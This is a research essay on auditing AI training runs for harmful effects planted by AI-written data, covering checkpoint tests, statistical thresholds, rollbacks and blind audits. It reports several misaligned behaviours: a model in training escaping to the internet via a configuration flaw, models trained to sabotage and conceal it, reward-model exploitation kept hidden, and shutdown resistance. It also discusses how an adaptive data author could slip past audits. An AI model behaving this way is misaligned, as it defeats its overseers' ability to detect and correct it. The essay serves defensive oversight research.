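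The most accurate forecasts come from Goodfire, a company that develops tools for examining the inside of models. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* deals with preference data, which consist of pairs of answers, one marked as better. The accompanying paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations down into many features that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Training should make features more common if they are more active in the preferred answers, and rarer if they are more active in the rejected ones.

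Bhalla and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs. For concepts across the whole dataset, the forecasts explained 90% of the variation in the actual changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). For changes tied to one kind of prompt, they explained 58%. Bhalla and colleagues note that such groups of prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data and may be too rare to change the model noticeably. A hidden effect confined to one topic would be a change of this second kind, which is harder to forecast.

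The method found things that ordinary tests missed. Sycophancy, or flattering and agreeing with users, had risen in replies to nonsensical questions about physics, though not overall. Goodfire also planted a tendency to mention goblins and reports that its tool identified this tendency. The planted examples made up 5% of the data, or about 13,000 pairs if that figure applies to the whole preference set. That many examples are much easier to detect than a few hundred documents. Goodfire sells the tool, so independent replication would be welcome.

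Forecasts like these can also guide the search for the harmful part of the data. In separate work on a harmful behaviour that arose by accident in OLMo 2, Goodfire ranked the preference pairs by their apparent contribution to the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and trained again. If the ranking is right, an auditor who ranks the data first may need far fewer runs than one who divides it at random.

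No published experiment appears to have tested any of these activation forecasts against a data author that knew the method. The nearest evidence is about predicting a dataset's effects by reading it. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that looked natural and whose effects AI readers failed to predict. They then asked 21 machine-learning researchers which of eight behaviours each of 64 datasets would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, while guessing would have been right half the time because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. A leading AI model was right 86% of the time, but it named the behaviour that the search had aimed for only 57% of the time. When it named another, it usually answered that the trained model would resist being shut down, which happened to be true of two thirds of the datasets. In each case, fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter model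 on 150 examples had already shown the effect.

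## What can checkpoints of the real run show, and when?

Checkpoints of the full run show how the data affect the model the developer wants to build. They have the same size, starting weights, data order and settings as that model, so the auditor doesn't have to ask whether a result will carry over from a cheaper run. No other measure in the audit has this advantage. But a checkpoint can reveal a hidden effect only after training has produced it. By the time a checkpoint fails a behaviour test, the developer has paid for all the training up to that point, and a possibly harmful model already exists.

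### What a check costs

The tests use very little compute compared with the run. In the earlier example, a model of 100 billion parameters trains on 2 trillion tokens. If the behaviour tests require it to process 20 million tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, one check takes $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about 0.0003% of the full run's compute.

A checkpoint from the middle of pretraining is harder to test than a finished model. It continues text instead of answering questions, and its scores fluctuate because the learning rate is still high. The auditor can deal with both problems by making a branch, a short annealing run on a copy of the checkpoint with instruction-tuning data in the mixture, while the main run continues. A branch of 20 billion tokens uses 1% of the full run's compute, so an auditor might test raw checkpoints dozens of times but make only five or ten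 branches.

### When emergent misalignment appears

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein) provides the most detailed evidence on timing, tracking emergent misalignment from checkpoint to checkpoint. The study fine-tuned 12 open models (4 billion to 671 billion parameters) on 5,400 examples of code with security flaws, and trained control copies on secure code. The models completed 240 sentences, three times each, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". One model's secure-code version wrote that it would end the friendship, while its insecure-code version wrote that it would threaten the person with a gun. An AI judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every completion from 0 to 10. A model counted as misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than the control.

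Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B (235 billion) were misaligned with both seeds tested. Three other models were misaligned with one seed. They included the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1, which is the same size as DeepSeek-V3.1, so size alone does not guarantee the effect. Across 13 models, including GPT-4o at an estimated 200 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the strength of the effect was 0.67.

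Training took about 40 steps. The table shows the last checkpoint at which each affected model was still clean, and how much of the insecure coding skill it had learned by then.

| Model | Last clean step | Skill learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
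| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 99% |

On average, the models had learned 93% of the skill before the misalignment showed. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can often avoid emergent misalignment by stopping early. For an auditor, the result also means that a model can nearly master its training task before an unwanted effect appears. An auditor who looked only at the last clean checkpoint of the DeepSeek base model, nine tenths of the way through training, would have passed the run.

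"Clean" here means only that the difference from the control was not statistically significant. If the 720 completions per model were independent, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, which is a quarter of the difference in GPT-4o after training (0.6). A checkpoint with an effect that small would therefore look clean one time in five, and some of the sudden late changes may have been gradual but undetected at first.

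The timing also depended on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, including one with only 4 billion parameters. The last clean checkpoint came at step 4 or earlier, when the training loss had completed on average 39% of its eventual fall. The DeepSeek base model had no clean checkpoint. They suggest that medical advice is closer in meaning to the test questions, many of which concern harm and safety.

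The medical results also bear on the dispute over whether emergent misalignment requires a very large model. It seemed to when models were trained on insecure code, but smaller models trained on medical advice also became misaligned, although larger ones were affected more strongly (a correlation of 0.90). An auditor therefore can't assume that every model under 200 billion parameters is safe.

Evidence from models of moderate size also casts doubt on the late onset. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several models, including two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, on narrow datasets such as the risky financial advice dataset from Turner and colleagues (2025). In most cases, misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, looking for one that taught the model the financial advice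 equally well but led to better behavior elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference, though they tested only one model and one dataset.

The two papers may disagree less than they seem to. Financial advice, like medical advice, is probably closer to the test questions than computer code is, and an insensitive test can make a steady rise look like a late onset. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume a long period in which the model has learned its task and remains harmless.

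The checkpoint study was also limited to two seeds and to low-rank fine-tuning, which may not behave like training all the weights. A second AI judge agreed only moderately with the first, slightly below the level researchers conventionally require, although the first judge was very consistent with itself. The training data consisted entirely of bad examples, so the effect could take much longer to appear in a pretraining run where suspect data make up 0.5% of the total, and nobody has measured how long.

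The result also depended on the behaviour test. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, 13 combinations of model and seed got significantly worse after training on insecure code, compared with 7 on the sentence completions. Only 5 of the 15 affected combinations got worse on both. In two combinations, truthfulness fell almost immediately, before the model had learned much of the task. An auditor who runs one convenient test often and the rest only at the end could miss an early change that another test would have shown.

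### When to check

A developer could space its checks by compute or by events in the run. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of the company's safety rules, discusses tests at each doubling of compute. That spacing makes sense across generations of models, but within one run the last doubling covers half of the training. If an effect arose just after the halfway check, the developer would train through the entire second half before finding it. Checking after every 5% of the run would reduce that delay to at most 5% of the run, provided the effect was strong enough to detect.

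Even spacing gives 20 checks. The auditor should add others around events that could change the model's behaviour quickly, such as a new data source, a change to the mixture, or a later batch of AI-written data. Checking just before and soon after each event shows its effect most directly.

Another good time to test a checkpoint is after the learning rate falls. Lowering the rate usually lowers the training loss, and Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment tended to follow the loss. A branch made before the fall can preview this stage, but the real run will spend much longer in it and may use different data.

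Between checks, the auditor can easily track the loss on each AI-written source. A sudden drop may mean that the model has passed a threshold like those in Gu and colleagues' experiments and has begun to learn something it previously ignored. A flat loss is less informative, because in the insecure-code experiment the misalignment often appeared after the model had almost stopped improving at the task. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite earlier research that detected emergent misalignment by comparing the direction in which training moved the weights with a known direction for misalignment. This method requires no test questions, but the evidence so far comes only from models with 7 billion parameters.

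### What to compare a checkpoint with

A full run normally has no control. Schreiber and Goldstein could train every model a second time on secure code, but a developer won't pay to repeat a full run without the AI-written data. A change in a checkpoint's score could therefore come from the suspect data, the other data or the model becoming more capable.

The auditor can use proxies to forecast how the full model's behaviour will change during training. The auditor saves the proxies' checkpoints at regular points, runs the same behaviour tests on them and extrapolates the scores from each point to the full model's size. Matching checkpoints by how far the average loss has fallen is probably better than matching them by the percentage of training tokens seen, because large models learn faster. The auditor then looks for checkpoints where the full model's scores differ from the forecast.

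This comparison is not very sensitive. Take a ladder of four proxies, each four times the size of the one below, with the largest at 1/10 of full size and a seed noise of 2 points. Its forecast of the full model's score has a standard error of 3 points. The full run adds its own seed noise, so the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{3^2 + 2^2} \approx 3.6$$

points, and only departures of about 7 points or more would stand out. Part of this error stays roughly constant during the run. If the forecast is 4 points too low at one check and 4 points too low at the next, the error cancels when the auditor looks at the change between them. So a jump between two checks is easier to detect than an effect that has been present from the beginning.

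When a score looks suspicious, the auditor can also use the checkpoints to run a controlled experiment. The auditor takes a checkpoint from before the doubtful data entered the run and trains two short branches from it, one on those data and one on trusted text about similar subjects. Because both branches start from the run's own weights, a difference between them is good evidence against the data. If the branches are similar, the data may still be harmful, because a short branch trains on less of the data than the full run does.

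After the full run finishes, the developer can also compare the forecast with the result and measure the transfer gap for each behaviour test, without any further training.

### Twenty chances of a false alarm

False alarms add up over repeated checks, as they do over behaviour tests. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% false-alarm rate, the probability that a harmless run raises at least one false alarm is

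$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%.$$

Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights and are often tested on the same questions, so their errors are not independent and the true figure is probably lower. It would still be far too high for a rule that stops a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars.

The simplest remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted false-alarm rate among the checks. For a total of 5% over 20 checks, each check may have a false-alarm rate of only 0.25%. This keeps the total at or below 5% however strongly the checks depend on one another. However, a score must then be 2.8 standard errors from its expected value to count as a failure, instead of 1.6.

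Because the auditor may add checks during the run, it helps to treat the permitted error as a budget. If check $k$ has a false-alarm rate of $\alpha_k$, the total stays within $\alpha$ as long as

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \le \alpha.$$

The auditor decides how to divide the 5% budget among the checks before seeing any scores. Allowing 0.1% for each of 20 routine checks, for example, would leave 3% for up to six extra checks at 0.5% each, which the auditor could run when the mixture changes or the learning rate falls. If the routine checks used the whole 5%, the auditor could not add another check without exceeding the limit.

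Medical researchers use similar budgets when they check a trial's results before it ends, and their methods can use less strict thresholds. But those methods assume that each new check adds patients to the same comparison. In a training run, each checkpoint is a different model and the effect may be changing, so the simple budget is safer.

A strict threshold delays detection more often than it prevents it, because most effects persist from one check to the next. Suppose a single check at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect. At the 0.25% level, the chance falls to 37%, but if the effect persists for five checks with independent errors, the chance that at least one detects it is about 90%. An effect that arises just before the end of the run is tested fewer times, which is a good reason to keep part of the error budget for the last checks.

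Testing in two steps loses less sensitivity. The auditor runs each test at the lenient 5% level and repeats any failed test with new questions, again at 5%. A harmless checkpoint fails both tests only 0.25% of the time, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent checks is about 4.9%. If the repeat uses four times as many questions, it will confirm nearly every real effect that the first test found. Only about one harmless check in 20 needs a repeat, so the repeats increase the total number of questions by about 20%.

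Repeating the test with new questions doesn't help if the checkpoint itself is unusual. Its weights may have moved by chance in a direction that slightly changes its behaviour, and the repeat will then confirm a real but temporary difference. Testing a checkpoint from a little later in the run can show whether the difference lasts.

These calculations cover one test per check. Running 20 behaviour tests at each of 20 checks makes 400 comparisons, and dividing a 5% false-alarm rate among them leaves 0.0125% for each. If a failed test only starts an investigation, the auditor can use the Benjamini–Hochberg method instead, which limits the expected proportion of flags that are false. Schreiber and Goldstein applied it to their 23 comparisons. It reduced the number of cases counted as misaligned from seven to six but didn't change which two models were consistently misaligned.

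### Pausing and rolling back

The developer should fix what follows a failed test before the run starts. A workable set of rules might be:

1. After a failed test, the auditor repeats it with new questions by a set deadline while the run continues.
2. If the repeat also fails, or nobody completes it in time, the run pauses automatically.
3. Investigators train branches with and without the suspect data and report to people who do not manage the run.
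4. The run resumes from where it paused only if the investigators can show that the result was harmless. Otherwise the developer removes the data and rolls back to an earlier checkpoint.

The second rule matters most, because without it an overworked team can let a run continue by not finishing the investigation. OpenAI has adopted a similar default for monitoring models' tool use during training. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers, far more than periodic behaviour tests would. A behaviour test needs a longer deadline, perhaps a day, because someone has to run new questions and examine the answers.

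Choosing a checkpoint for a rollback is hard because the last one to pass may already contain a weaker form of the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein tested this by prompting their last clean checkpoints with instructions that encouraged bad behaviour. The clean Qwen3-235B checkpoint gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the control. The clean DeepSeek-V3.1 checkpoint was mostly closer to its control. Stopping early had apparently prevented the misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1 but only made it less visible in Qwen3-235B.

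The developer therefore needs to go back further than the last clean check, ideally to a point before the suspect data entered. If those data were spread evenly through the run, no such point exists, and a rollback only reduces how much of them the model has trained on. If the developer held back all AI-written data until 80% of the run was complete, rolling back to that point would lose at most 20% of the run. Late data may leave a stronger trace in the finished model because less training follows them, but that also makes an effect easier to detect.

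A rollback must also cover everything the discarded model produced. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI's training guidelines recommend that developers be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as writing data or grading another model's answers. Otherwise a developer could delete a bad checkpoint but keep the training data it wrote.

### Effects that come too late or too early

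Checks can't detect changes that happen after the last one, so the developer should run the final check on the finished model and repeat it after every later stage of training. Pretraining checkpoints can overstate or understate an effect in the model that users will receive. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning removed most of a preference that was plain in the base models. An effect could also be invisible in the base model and appear only when post-training teaches the model to act as an assistant. Branches with some instruction tuning reduce this problem, but they can't reproduce weeks of reinforcement learning.

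An early checkpoint that can't yet write a working program can't sabotage one skilfully, so it will pass a test for sabotage. The auditor should pair each behaviour test with a test of the ability that behaviour requires, and record the result as "not yet testable" until the model has that ability. For the most worrying behaviours, such as deception over a long task, this may leave only a few useful checks near the end of the run. A model may also pass because the tests don't elicit the behaviour.

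Scheduled checks come too late for some harm, because during reinforcement learning a model acts in software environments and may do damage while it trains. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI model in training used a configuration flaw to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and it now has a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A check after every 5% of a run would not have helped against an incident like that. Live monitoring of actions is a separate safeguard, but it reveals little about a model that behaves well in training and has learned a hidden preference.

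### What developers do during training

OpenAI's stated requirements have become firmer during 2026. In May, its *Frontier Governance Framework* said that risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's lifecycle, including during development. An older rule in its *Preparedness Framework* was stricter but narrower, requiring safeguards during development only for models that had reached the "Critical" level of dangerous capability. In August, while holding back its largest run during smaller-scale tests, OpenAI began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

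In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that an AI safety case can't yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power.

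Several of the guidelines that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* resemble stopping rules. A run pauses automatically if nobody responds in time to a priority alert. A member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a report, and any of the senior leaders who review it can veto the run. If a discovery such as a security flaw could invalidate the safety case, the developer activates a plan to pause every run that depends on that case.

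By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a current process that includes safety cases, requires evidence throughout training, and reviews safety before a model advances to the next stage. The company accepts that this slows its releases. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* gives the clearest description of a check on a run in progress. During reinforcement learning, the company counts how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour at successive training steps, and uses the trend to help decide whether to continue, change or pause the run. It acknowledges that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to observe.

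These measures resemble a checkpoint schedule for reinforcement learning, but they leave much of the proxy audit's problem unsolved. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the September guidelines apply to the reinforcement-learning stage. They include reviews of training datasets at that stage, but an AI may also have written data for pretraining. OpenAI's published descriptions don't give the spacing of its checks, the score that would trigger a pause or any correction for repeated testing. A developer may have good reasons to keep the exact numbers from its models, but outside experts would need them to judge how often the checks would catch a problem.

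Some outside evaluators may now be able to examine checkpoints. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they can receive model checkpoints and training data where an assessment needs them, and that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. One claim that Apollo will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions. That assessment comes closer to examining what training did to a model than a test of the finished product does. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Apollo also can't publish what it learns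 from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

### The pressure to finish

A run becomes harder to stop as it nears completion. Stopping after a failed check saves 90% of the compute when the run is 10% complete, but only 10% when it is 90% complete, by which point the developer is close to having a model it can sell. The money already spent shouldn't influence the decision, but the developer will be tempted to finish the run and investigate afterwards because finishing costs little more. Since hidden effects may appear late and many abilities can be tested only late, the strongest evidence is likely to come when the developer is least willing to stop.

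Competition adds to the pressure to dismiss a late failure. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI says that its autumn pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It proposes common standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind. Until those exist, an auditor should expect arguments that a late failure is probably noise. A threshold fixed before the run makes those arguments harder to win, as does a veto held by someone whose pay doesn't depend on the release date.

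A developer can finish the run and still hold back the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But it would then have to guard the finished model, and its own staff might want to use that model to write data for the next one. A delay before training begins, like Anthropic's, is less wasteful because the developer can still change the data without throwing away any of the run.

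## How can the audit itself be tested, and what do its parts miss together?

A developer can test an audit by having a separate team plant harmless effects in some datasets and counting how many the auditors find. The developer should also count the effects that every measure misses, because sweeps, random proxy sizes, full-size runs on part of the data and checkpoint checks all judge models by behaviour tests. If no test leads a model to show an effect, the auditor won't find it by training more models or larger ones.

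This can happen even when nobody is hiding anything. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills, which was found after deployment to have made the model more dishonest. Anthropic used the finding to improve the next version's training.

### When measures fail together

Suppose that each of the four measures misses 30% of hidden effects. If their errors are independent, all four miss the same effect $0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%$ of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, they all miss the same 30%, and using four measures catches no more than using one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about AI safety techniques in general, and concludes that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often.

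A real audit probably lies somewhere between these extremes. Let $s$ be the fraction of effects that no behaviour test elicits, and let $u$ be each measure's miss rate on the rest. If errors on the rest are independent, the four measures together miss

$$s + (1-s)\,u^4.$$

If $s = 10\%$ and each measure misses 30% of effects overall, then $u \approx 22\%$ and the four measures together miss 10.2% of effects. A fifth measure using the same tests would lower this only to about 10.05%, while better tests that halved $s$ would lower it to 5.2%. An auditor should therefore spend the next part of the budget here on tests instead of training runs.

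Nobody has measured how strongly the errors of these four measures are correlated, but there is evidence from another kind of layered defence. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. The defences' misses were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that the experimenters could measure, with coefficients from 0.30 to 0.75. If two audit measures each missed 30% of effects and their misses were correlated to that degree, both would miss the same 15% to 25% of effects, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. Almost all of the correlation disappeared when the experimenters compared attacks of similar difficulty, so much of it may have arisen because some attacks were hard for every defence to catch.

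### Making the tests less alike

One remedy is to write some of the behaviour tests after the data author has committed to the data, so that the test writers can read it and add questions about its subjects. But new questions help less if they come from the same list of worries as the old ones.

Giving each measure its own testers addresses that problem more directly. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if models from one family write software, defend it and test it, all three stages share blind spots. It also cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, which strengthens the case for including people among the testers. A sweep still needs the same tests at every size, or the auditor can't fit a trend. Each measure could therefore use a common core of tests and add others from its own team.

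In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that different methods find different things. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily disclose. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

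When the investigator could also read summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing agent, its overall success fell to 30.9%. It identified a tendency to defer to mistaken users more often (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but a tendency to withhold information for the sake of animals less often (37 of 64, down from 60). It also asked the model far fewer questions when it had the summaries. Two investigators, each with one source of evidence, might therefore have done well on both behaviours.

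Variety helped much less with the models that had received the most effective training against confessing. In this hardest group, success averaged 22.2% across all methods. Nine of the twelve added tools did worse than conversation alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool overall succeeded in 58.0% of runs, but mostly because it worked well on the easier models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark whose models are all trained in one way could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

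Inspecting a model's internals is the remedy that depends least on how the model answers, but results so far are mixed. In *AuditBench*, five such tools raised average success on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but slightly lowered it on the models trained more strongly not to confess. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors to recognise lies by four language models. Most of the benefit of access came from a single hidden layer. On unfamiliar kinds of lies, more access did not always help.

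Proxy auditors have an advantage here because they can compare each proxy's internals with its control's. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. That agent inferred the subject of the training data significantly more accurately than agents that could only question the model.

Auditors can also fine-tune the model lightly on a small, fixed set of examples and check which behaviours appear. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that this revealed hidden behaviours in controlled settings. The auditors did not need to know when the behaviour would normally appear, and the examples did not have to resemble it closely. The method still needs to be compared with other ways of auditing.

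Forecasts from activations can add a check on the data before training. Having an AI read the data is less reliable. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o failed to notice the biases in their datasets even when the instructions explained how such biases can pass through unrelated text. For 20% of the datasets in the collection by Ye and colleagues, none of three AI readers identified the intended effect, although they knew it was one of eight.

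### Measuring the detection rate

A planted-effect trial needs a planting team that has no contact with the auditors. The team prepares some datasets with a harmless effect, such as a preference for an invented brand of tea, and some without. The auditors don't know how many of each there are. They record a verdict from every measure on every dataset before the planting team reveals which datasets had effects.

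The planting team also has to train the full-size model on each dataset. If the effect doesn't appear in that model, an audit that passed the dataset has missed nothing. A second judge should confirm the result, because the first may be too generous. When Ye and colleagues had a stronger AI judge rescore the models trained on their 9,119 candidate datasets, only 72% of the datasets still counted as producing the intended effect.

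Testing the audit on clean datasets is just as important, because an auditor who expects to find a problem may report one that isn't there. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a blind AI auditor read answers from a Llama model with no planted quirk. With one way of questioning the model, the auditor correctly concluded that it had no hidden quirk in only 8% of trials. With two others, it did so in about half. When it was wrong, it typically reported that the model had a goal of keeping users engaged. An audit with false-alarm rates this high would be useless for deciding which training runs to approve, even if it detected many planted effects.

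The clean datasets should come from the same AI author and go through the same processing. Otherwise the auditors may learn to recognise the planting team's habits, and the measured detection rate will be too high.

Accidental effects complicate the scoring. The machine-learning researchers tested by Ye and colleagues had a 63% success rate, but this falls to 21% if only the intended behaviour counts as a right answer, when guessing would score 12.5%. A planting team should therefore measure all the behaviours it can, so that it doesn't record a correct warning about an accidental effect as a false alarm.

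Small trials leave a great deal of uncertainty even when the auditors make no mistakes. If they detect all $n$ planted effects, the highest miss rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Planted effects, all detected | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

To support a claim that four measures together miss fewer than 1% of effects, an audit would need about 300 planted effects and no joint misses. Detecting a shared weakness takes far fewer. If each measure misses 30 of 100 planted effects and the misses are independent, we would expect all four to miss about one of the same effects. If all four missed ten, that would be strong evidence that they tend to miss the same effects.

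These rates apply only to the kinds of effects in the trial. If the planting team takes its ideas from the same list as the test writers, the trial will contain few effects that the tests fail to elicit, and $s$ will look smaller than it is.

### Letting the other side respond

A planted effect stays the same however the audit works, but a real author may adapt. Forethought proposes a research loop that allows for this, in which an attacking team tries to get harmful data past a defending team. The attackers win only if the trained model both avoids detection and misbehaves when deployed. The loop runs as follows:

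1. The defenders set up the best filters and audits they know, then freeze them.
2. The attackers look for data that get past this fixed defence. If they fail, the organisers give them more to work with, such as control of more data or repeated attempts against the same defence.
3. Once an attack succeeds, the attackers freeze it and the defenders improve their methods until they reliably stop it.
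4. If the defenders can't manage this, the organisers give them more resources or information, such as records of where each piece of data came from.
5. The attackers then start again on the improved defence.

The defences Forethought describes are data filters and audits of trained models, so a proxy audit would be an additional defence. The attackers should know the audit's whole method but not its random draws. Forethought's note is explicitly rough and reports no results from running the loop.

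A detection rate measured against a fixed attack overstates safety because the defenders have had time to fit their methods to that attack. Suppose they raise their detection rate from 60% to 95% against a fixed attack, but the rate falls to 70% once the attackers can adapt. A developer facing an adaptive author should plan for 70% or less. Testing against a fixed defence can also understate safety, since an attack that beats it may fail once the defenders respond. A fairer final test would use attackers who took no part in the earlier rounds and give them time to adapt.

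The result should include the attackers' effort as well as their success rate. If an audit stops 95% of independent attempts, an author who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Recording how success grows with the number of attempts would give a rough measure of how much effort evasion takes.

### What blind audits have found

The closest experiments so far are blind audits of finished models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, and described them in AI-written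 documents. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to keep quiet about it. The model also began to exploit the other five, which suggests it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models.

| Team | What it used | Hours until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model internals and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model internals and training data | 11 | 31 |
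| 3 | Conversation and training data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation only | Not found after 14 | More than 70 |

All three successful teams found the AI-written documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining documents they received. Team 3 shows most clearly what access to the data contributed, because it had the model's weights but in practice only prompted the model. In response, the model mentioned reward models, which gave the team terms to search for in the data. Team 4 also saw odd behaviour but could not rule out that someone had directly trained the model to behave that way, and it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Team 4 came from outside Anthropic and had less time for the last stage, so the comparison is imperfect.

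This suggests that a proxy auditor, who always has the data, could use strange behaviour in a proxy to decide what to search for. But the game probably exaggerates how much searching helps, because the documents stated the invented errors outright, appeared next to one another in the corpus and often reused the same fictional names. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that a real model's objectives may not be obvious from its data. An author trying to hide an effect would have good reason not to describe it in the data.

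Anthropic's January 2026 audit tested the procedure the company uses before releasing a model. Treutlein and colleagues trained five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three to sabotage work at Anthropic and two on harmless material. Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations per model, and a human auditor had two hours to judge all five models. He estimated the chance that each model was trying to sabotage the company at above 97% for the three models trained to sabotage and below 50% for the other two.

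On its own, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two, but this evidence was lost in its overall summaries and average scores, partly because even the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Auditors of proxies should also read individual answers.

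The result is encouraging for catching careless data authors, but three detections out of three are compatible with a detection rate as low as 37%, and two harmless models are too few to say much about false alarms. Treutlein and colleagues did not train any saboteur to conceal its behaviour from auditors, or test models that recognise when they are being evaluated. The auditor examined the suspect model itself, so the experiment gives no evidence about whether a smaller proxy would have shown the same sabotage.

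### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested random proxy sizes, sweeps, full-size runs on part of the data and checkpoint checks against an adaptive data author. The staged test at Scale AI had no proxy audit, and in the study by Ye and colleagues, the people and AI systems making predictions only read the data.

A first experiment could be fairly small. The "full-size" model could have 1 billion parameters and train on 20 billion tokens, since Graf and colleagues measured shifts in preference in a model of about this size. An AI author would write 0.01% of the text, or 2 million tokens per dataset, with the harmless aim of making the model favour one of two invented companies. The experiment needs three groups of 40 datasets:

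- In one group, the author doesn't know about the audit.
- In another, it knows the full method and receives the verdicts after every ten datasets, but never learns the random draws in advance.
- In the clean group, the same AI writes about the same subjects with no hidden aim.

The auditors don't know which group a dataset belongs to. They apply all four measures to each dataset and record the verdicts separately. Some of the tests they use were written before the data, and some were written afterwards by another team.

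If the largest proxy is 1/3 of full size, a sweep takes at most 15% of a full run's compute and a run at a random size takes at most 11%. Training a full-size model on part of the data might take another 10%. The full run supplies the checkpoints and shows whether the effect appears. Together these take about as much compute as 1.36 full runs per dataset, or 177 for the 120 datasets and ten openly labelled controls. Each full run needs $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, which takes about 83 hours on a chip that performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second. The experiment would take about ten days on 64 such chips.

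If every planted effect appeared in the full run, groups of 40 would give about an 80% chance of noticing a drop in the detection rate from 80% to 50%. Some effects probably won't appear, which would leave fewer cases to compare. But those failures would give the first direct measurement of how precisely an AI author can target the effects it plants.

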